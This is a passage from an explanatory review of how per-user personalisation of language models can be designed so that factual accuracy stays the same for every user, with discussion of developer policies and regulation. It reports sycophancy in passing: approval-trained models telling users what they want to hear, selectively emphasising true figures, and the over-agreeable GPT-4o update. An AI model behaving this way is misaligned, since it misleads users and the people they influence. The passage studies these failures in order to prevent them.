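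The method takes little computation, since one small batch from each of three question sets was enough to measure sensitivity. But it protects only what those questions test. If none of them includes a user's mistaken opinion, the penalty may not protect the weights that help the model disagree. Another limitation is that Sliwa and colleagues trained on mathematics rather than on one person's data.

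Mixing general examples into the personal data is an older remedy for forgetting. Wigbels and colleagues cite research showing that training on narrow text without this mixture damages general abilities, and that using a larger model doesn't reliably prevent the damage. In Deng's test on product reviewers, mixing in general instructions did about as well as the other changes to training. As with LaLoRA, the examples would need to include corrections of mistaken users to preserve independent judgement. Even that may not be enough, since Williams and colleagues found that large amounts of ordinary safety data did little to stop a model from learning harmful habits from simulated users' ratings.

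### Showing the profile only when a question needs it

The most direct way to keep a user's history out of factual answers is to withhold it from the model. But Hu and colleagues found that many memory systems retrieve stored memories even when these have little to do with the question.

A developer can tell the model when to use a user's history. One prompt in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) allows a model to personalise the framing and examples of a factual answer "even if the core answer is the same for everyone". This takes almost no extra work, but it depends on the model following the instruction while the history is still in its context.

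*PersonaDual* first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,000 examples of two kinds of reasoning: an objective mode, written without access to the user's profile, and a personal mode that draws on it. It then used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to use each. For every question, the model wrote the same number of answers in each mode, and the training favoured whichever mode earned the higher average reward.

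Across five tests of knowledge and reasoning, the original model got 46.0% right when its prompt contained an irrelevant profile. The trained model got 54.0%, close to the 54.7% reported without a profile. Most of this gain probably came from the extra training, because a model trained only for objective reasoning scored 52.7% with the same irrelevant profiles. The ability to switch mattered more on personal tasks. The switching model picked the answer a given user would prefer 77.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model trained only for objective reasoning.

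The method needs training questions with known answers, and it can choose the wrong mode. The profile remains in the prompt in objective mode, and the model is only trained to ignore it. A separate filter that removes the profile would give a firmer guarantee that it doesn't affect the answer.

It is hard to build one such filter that works for everyone. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) tested how well a simple classifier could predict which stored facts about a user would be useful later. On one dataset of 20 users, its AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.76 when trained on the same user's facts and 0.62 when trained on the other 19 users' facts. On another dataset, the figures were 0.72 and 0.67. So some of what makes a memory useful is common to everyone, and some is personal. But a filter that learns from one user's approval could learn to let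 in memories that lead to flattering answers, which is the problem it was meant to prevent.

After personalisation training, a system can load a user's adapter only for certain tasks, such as drafting emails. The shared model could answer questions about medicine or history without the adapter.

### Putting facts in retrieval and style in adapters

Deng found that adapters can capture style better, while retrieval is better at recognising what a user never mentioned, which suggests using adapters for style and retrieval for facts. Li and colleagues found a similar split in *InterviewSim*. Compared with putting interviews in the prompt, training a separate adapter for each of 100 public figures on their interviews raised similarity to the person's personality from 74.8% to 77.8%, but also raised the rate at which answers contradicted known facts about the person from 13.8% to 16.6%.

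A system that separates facts from style would look up facts in a store that people can read and correct, and use the adapter only for wording. It would need a way to choose between the store and the adapter for each request. Deng tested several ways of choosing on questions about invented users' lives, and scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed cases and false alarms. A small classifier that read only the question scored 0.66 on Qwen3-4B and 0.72 on Llama-3.1-8B. A method based on the models' own confidence scored 0.58 and 0.57.

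Deng concludes that choosing between the two systems is mostly a matter of classifying questions. However, the wording of the test questions may have revealed whether the fact was present. Deng's examples ask "what city" someone lives in when the fact is present, and whether they "ever mentioned" something when it is absent. In real use, "Did I ever mention a peanut allergy?" reads the same whether or not the user did. A classifier could more plausibly separate requests for facts from requests for writing, but Deng did not test that.

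Many requests involve both facts and style, so the system can't send them entirely to either the retrieval system or the style adapter. If someone asks for a newsletter paragraph about vaccine safety in their own style, the system would have to retrieve the facts, write a neutral draft and have the adapter restyle it, which could change the facts. Retrieval makes facts easier to correct, but the retrieved facts can still be wrong, since a store of the user's old conversations will contain the user's old mistakes.

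An adapter may also be hard to override with instructions. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) reports that OPPU's per-user adapters fitted each user's past style so closely that the model stopped following requests for a conflicting style. The paper therefore tests OPPU only without such requests. Prompting a personal model not to change facts may be similarly ineffective, though this hasn't been shown.

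### Replacing private adapters with shared components

Sui and colleagues' LINEUP, from October 2026, greatly reduces how much of the model a single user's data can change. The developer first trains 32 small components on many users' data. The system then uses a new user's history to shortlist some of these components, and activates four of them for each request. Finally, it fits eight numbers to the user, which control a correction also learned from other people, and keeps everything else fixed.

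Most of the benefit comes from the shared components. With these alone, LINEUP tagged films as a particular user would 63.4% of the time. Adding the eight numbers, set from the user's history without fitting, raised this to 63.9%, and fitting them raised it to 64.5%. A private OPPU adapter scored 61.9%. LINEUP also stores only 16 bytes per user. For 1,024 users, the total is about 151 megabytes, compared with 8.6 gigabytes for private adapters.

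This design could make personal models easier to check. A developer can't realistically inspect millions of separate adapters, but could test the 32 shared components on factual questions and then try many settings of the eight numbers. If some combination made the model less accurate, the developer could fix it for everyone.

The method doesn't prevent the shared components from encoding facts, though. If one component makes the model more agreeable, the method could select it based on a user's history, and one number is enough to strengthen a single habit. Mukherjee and colleagues similarly found that smaller adapters did little to contain sycophancy except by learning less. Sui and colleagues' six tasks measure how well the model matches each user, so the results don't show whether its factual knowledge changes. The model could also fail to produce an unusual style that a user requests,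 because it can only combine components learned from what other users needed.

### Which methods have faced a trained personal model

| Method | Where it acts | What it needs to know about the truth | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pref-Aligner | The finished answer | Nothing beyond what the model knows | Preferences in the prompt |
| Restyling adapter | The finished answer | Nothing | An adapter trained on one author's papers |
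| FPPS | One layer, while the model writes | Sample questions with correct answers | Histories in the prompt |
| Agreement penalty | The reward | Which of the user's beliefs are false | Theory only, in its minimal form |
| Mixed reward | The reward | A shared score that favours true answers | Pooled ratings, in the GPT-4o update |
| KL penalty | How far training moves the model | Nothing, but it assumes the shared model is right | Adapters trained on individual users' reviews |
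| LaLoRA | Individual adapter weights | Sample questions with correct answers | An adapter trained on mathematics |
| Learned switch between modes | The model's reasoning | Training questions with correct answers | Profiles in the prompt |
| Facts in retrieval, style in adapters | Where the system keeps user data | Nothing about the world | Adapters trained on invented users and real writers |
| LINEUP | Which numbers a user's data can change | Nothing | Weights fitted to real users' histories |

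The tests on models whose weights were tuned to one person measured style, ratings, facts about the user or whether a paragraph's content was preserved. None measured whether the model retained its knowledge of the world, and none trained the model on a person's ratings of its answers.

To test the safeguards directly, researchers would train several personal models on the same user's ratings, one with no safeguard and each of the others with a different one. They would then ask every model factual questions that the user is known to get wrong, both with and without the user's opinion in the prompt. The user would also compare each model's style with the shared model's in a blind test. Both measurements are necessary because a model can score perfectly on facts if its safeguard prevents it from adapting at all.

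## Which claims to hold fixed, and who decides

A safeguard that keeps facts fixed while style adapts needs a way to tell which claims are facts. Fixing every factual claim is too crude a rule, because some factual questions have no agreed answer and the answers to others depend on the user's health, job or country.

A better rule is that factual content may depend on a user's circumstances, but not on their opinions or what they like to hear. For example, the measles vaccine contains a live virus, and doctors don't give it during pregnancy. A pregnant woman and a man of the same age who ask whether to have it should therefore get different answers. But two pregnant women in the same state of health should get the same facts, even if one of them distrusts vaccines.

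### Five kinds of claim

| Kind of claim | Example | What should stay the same | What can vary by user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Vaccines don't cause autism | The verdict and the confidence behind it | Wording, detail, how much background to explain |
| Contested evidence | How many jobs a higher minimum wage would cost | The range of estimates and why they differ | Order, technical depth, choice of illustrations |
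| Value judgement | Whether higher pay is worth some lost jobs | The relevant facts, and the existence of serious disagreement | Which values the advice serves, if the user has stated theirs |
| Taste | Free verse is better than rhyme | Nothing | Everything |
| Personal experience | "My sister humiliated me at dinner" | The recognition that this is one person's account | How much the answer dwells on the user's feelings |

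Most real questions contain several kinds of claim, so a system that classifies whole questions will often go wrong.

Calling a vaccine "safe" combines well-established facts about the rates of side effects with a value judgement that the risks are worth taking. Hardly anyone who knows how dangerous measles is would dispute that judgement about the measles vaccine for a healthy child. A model could spend longer on side effects with a worried parent, provided that it gave every parent the same rates and the same comparison with the risks of the disease.

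The evidence on the effect of a minimum wage is contested, so a model should describe the disagreement the same way to every user. Giving every user the same single figure would be consistent but overconfident.

Religious doctrine doesn't fit well in the table. What the Catholic Church teaches about the Eucharist is a matter of fact, and a model should report it the same way to believers and atheists. Whether the teaching is true isn't a matter of taste, but evidence can't settle it to everyone's satisfaction either. A model can reasonably answer from within a tradition when the user asks it to, as long as it makes clear that it is doing so. But if a doctrine includes a claim about the physical world, such as that the Earth is 6,000 years old, the model should give the same scientific answer whatever the user's faith.

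A user describing a quarrel knows how they felt, and is usually the model's only source for what happened. The model can accept the feelings and still make its verdict conditional on the account being complete. It has much less reason to accept the user's view of the other person's motives. One way to test whether a model sides with whoever is asking is to tell it the same story from both sides. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes a programme whose presenter tried this on ChatGPT with an invented argument. If a model finds each party blameless when that party tells the story, its verdict depends on who is telling it.

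### How true sentences can mislead

In July 2019, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated the effects of raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour by 2025. Its central estimates were that 1.3 million workers would lose their jobs and 1.3 million people would rise out of poverty. A model trained on approval might mention only the poverty figure to a union organiser and only the job losses to a restaurant owner. It could also tell the owner that losses might reach 3.7 million and the organiser that they might be close to zero, the two ends of the Office's likely range. Each sentence would be accurate, so a fact checker that examined them one by one would find no errors.

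Gârbacea says a system may freely adapt emphasis, style and tone because they mainly affect the user, but must keep factual accuracy the same for everyone. The minimum wage example shows that these two rules can conflict. Emphasis also affects people other than the user, because users vote and give advice based on what they have read.

Researchers could detect this kind of distortion by testing what readers believe rather than checking individual sentences. They would give one group the organiser's answer and another the owner's, then ask both how many jobs the policy would probably eliminate. If the groups gave very different estimates, personalisation would have changed a factual belief.

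Including any fact that would substantially change the reader's conclusion is a more workable standard than giving each side equal space, which would mislead readers about vaccines and autism. An answer can do this briefly enough for a user who dislikes detail, as in "Estimates run from almost no lost jobs to 3.7 million."

### Three tiers of limits

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) divides decisions about a model's output into three tiers. In the first, the company that provides the model must block output that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence. In the second, that company, or another company building an application on its model, can forbid or require other kinds of output. In the third, users decide everything else. A lower tier can't override a higher one, so users can't use personalisation to remove a company's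 restrictions.

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024, *Nature Machine Intelligence*), a later version of the 2023 paper, keeps this structure. The law sets the outer limits, each organisation sets its own limits within them, and users are free to choose within those. Users might choose the reading level, the style and what the model remembers. Each company would decide which political views users could choose, so one developer might let them align a model with far-left or far-right values while another allowed only centrist positions. The 2023 paper had suggested a firmer limit, under which models could express different political views but not fascist ones.

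Neither version has a separate tier for facts. Most false statements are legal, so a rule against telling a user that vaccines cause autism would belong to the second tier, where companies have discretion. So would a requirement to present several viewpoints on contentious topics, such as the 2023 paper's example of legalising cannabis. The tiers therefore leave most decisions about facts to companies, with little guidance on what to decide. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't specified the principles for assigning rules to tiers. They also point out that anyone with enough skill and computing power could run an openly released model without a responsible company's limits.

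### What developers have promised

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, comes closest to a published rule on this question. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 25 March 2026) distinguishes two kinds of default behaviour. Guidelines, which cover things like tone, can shift in response to implicit cues. Truthfulness and objectivity are "user-level" defaults, which change only when someone explicitly asks. OpenAI's reason is that an explicit instruction keeps the change visible when a user wants a different factual stance.

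Under this distinction, personalisation training would let ratings change a model's tone but not its factual claims, because a thumbs-up is only an implicit cue. OpenAI does not promise this, since its rule was written for how a model responds to instructions and context, not for training on one person's ratings.

The distinction may protect accuracy better than calibration. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version of the spec made objectivity and not lying user-level rules, but made expressing uncertainty only a guideline. A user who disliked hedging could therefore have made the model sound more certain without asking for that.

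OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has a subsection on how the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what someone wants (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). It also drops much of the detailed style guidance. Under the new version, the model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and it shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

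Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version of the spec still distinguishes explicit instructions from implicit cues. In the passages he quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that optimises for immediate approval or privately decides what someone "really" wants. Instead, the model should raise considerations the user may have missed and leave the decision to them. This is sensible for OpenAI's example, an angry email, but less helpful for deciding how much of a disputed literature to include in an answer. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

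Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on rules, but it does treat contested and settled claims differently. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and by default not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even when that is unwelcome. The constitution also rules out flattery. Users can adjust some defaults, for instance by asking for harsher feedback or permitting swearing.

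These documents describe the companies' aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally produce different behavior. The February 2025 Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic, yet OpenAI released its over-agreeable GPT-4o update two months later. Neither company's document appears to limit how far one user's ratings may change a model's weights, which is unsurprising because neither company sells a model trained that way.

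### Three ways to be pluralist

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three alternatives for a developer who doesn't want to choose one view for everyone. An Overton-pluralistic model covers every reasonable answer. A steerable model can faithfully adopt a particular perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

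Suppose 60% of a country's people support a higher minimum wage and 40% oppose it. If a user asked whether the wage should rise, an Overton-pluralistic model would set out the main positions in a single answer. A steerable model could argue as a trade unionist or as a free-market economist. A distributionally pluralistic model would answer yes 60% of the time, so a user who asked only once would get one side.

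Matching a population's views is useful for simulating a survey but is a poor way to inform someone, and it is clearly wrong for settled facts. If 20% of a population believed that vaccines cause autism, a model that matched those views would give one user in five that false answer.

Steerability is the closest of the three to personalisation, and it is safest when the user asks for a perspective and knows they are getting one. A model that learned from the user's ratings to argue as a trade unionist might write the same words as a model asked to do so, but the user could mistake them for a neutral account. This is a good reason to present the range of views by default on contested evidence and values, and to adopt a single perspective only on request. Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable enough to include in that range, and whoever does so has a great deal of influence.

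### A right to an unpersonalised answer

The European Union's Digital Services Act offers a precedent that doesn't require anyone to decide what is true. Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to assess or predict things like a person's interests or behaviour. The option without profiling doesn't have to be the default.

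It is less clear whether this duty could cover chatbots. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of about 120 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. But the Act defines a recommender system as one that suggests or prioritises information for a service's users. Choosing which web pages to cite fits that definition fairly well, and better than writing an answer does.

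Newer rules specific to chatbots mostly address other dangers. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to make clear that the chatbot is an AI if people might otherwise be misled, but it doesn't require them to offer an unpersonalised mode.

Some companies let users get answers without personalization. TWiT.tv describes a setting for temporary chats in ChatGPT that leaves out the user's saved memories and custom instructions. For a model with a per-user adapter, the equivalent would be to answer without loading the adapter. It would be most useful to show the personal and shared answers side by side, so that users could notice omissions.

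An unpersonalised option is a modest safeguard. It works only for people who think to use it, and people who agree with their personalised model's answers have the least reason to use it. Switching off personalisation doesn't undo its past effects on the user's beliefs, just as X users who left the algorithmic feed kept following the accounts it had promoted. The unpersonalised model's answers may also be slanted.

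### The objection that a fixed core imposes a worldview

The main objection to a shared factual anchor is that whoever builds it imposes their own worldview on everyone else. The people who shape models are few and unrepresentative. Kirk and colleagues cite one early project in which five contractors supplied half of the feedback data, and another in which about 20 workers supplied 80%. Gârbacea cites research in which models' opinions correlated more closely with those of liberal, educated, Western people than with those of other groups, with correlations up to 0.3 higher. Models also tend to describe a Western wedding when asked what a wedding looks like.

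Companies also make mistakes about what is settled. In February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made, then stopped in May as investigations into the virus's origin continued. A similar mistake in the fixed core of a widely used model could affect hundreds of millions of private conversations.

The best reply is that the core of fixed claims can be narrow, with only claims backed by strong evidence that anyone can examine and an honest account of the uncertainty about the rest. Opinions about politics and default images of weddings, which account for most of the measured bias, don't belong in it. OpenAI makes a related argument about values. It doesn't want to train models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because it would then be judging morality on a very broad scale.

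Removing the core wouldn't free users from the makers' influence either, because every personal model inherits most of its behaviour from the same base model. It would also have worked badly for questions about the origin of COVID-19, because users would have heard their existing views about a laboratory origin confirmed, whatever the evidence was at the time.

This reply is strong for claims like the one about vaccines and autism. It is much weaker for claims near the boundary between settled and contested, because deciding that a question is settled is itself a judgement, and people who reject the core will often reject the experts it relies on. A developer has to risk either silencing reasonable people by treating an open question as settled or creating false balance by treating a settled question as open. How much of each risk to accept is partly a question of values. When it is truly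 unclear whether a claim is settled, it seems better to treat it as contested and hold the description of the evidence fixed, since this is easier to correct later than a flat verdict.

The reply also doesn't establish who should have the final say. Gârbacea suggests that limits on personalisation could gain legitimacy from open deliberation and a process for contesting them, much as legal systems make rules for people with different values. OpenAI publishes its Spec and invites criticism, but it sets the boundaries itself. Under the Digital Services Act, someone whose post a platform removes can take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decisions aren't binding. There appears to be no comparable process for someone who thinks a chatbot has treated an open question as settled.
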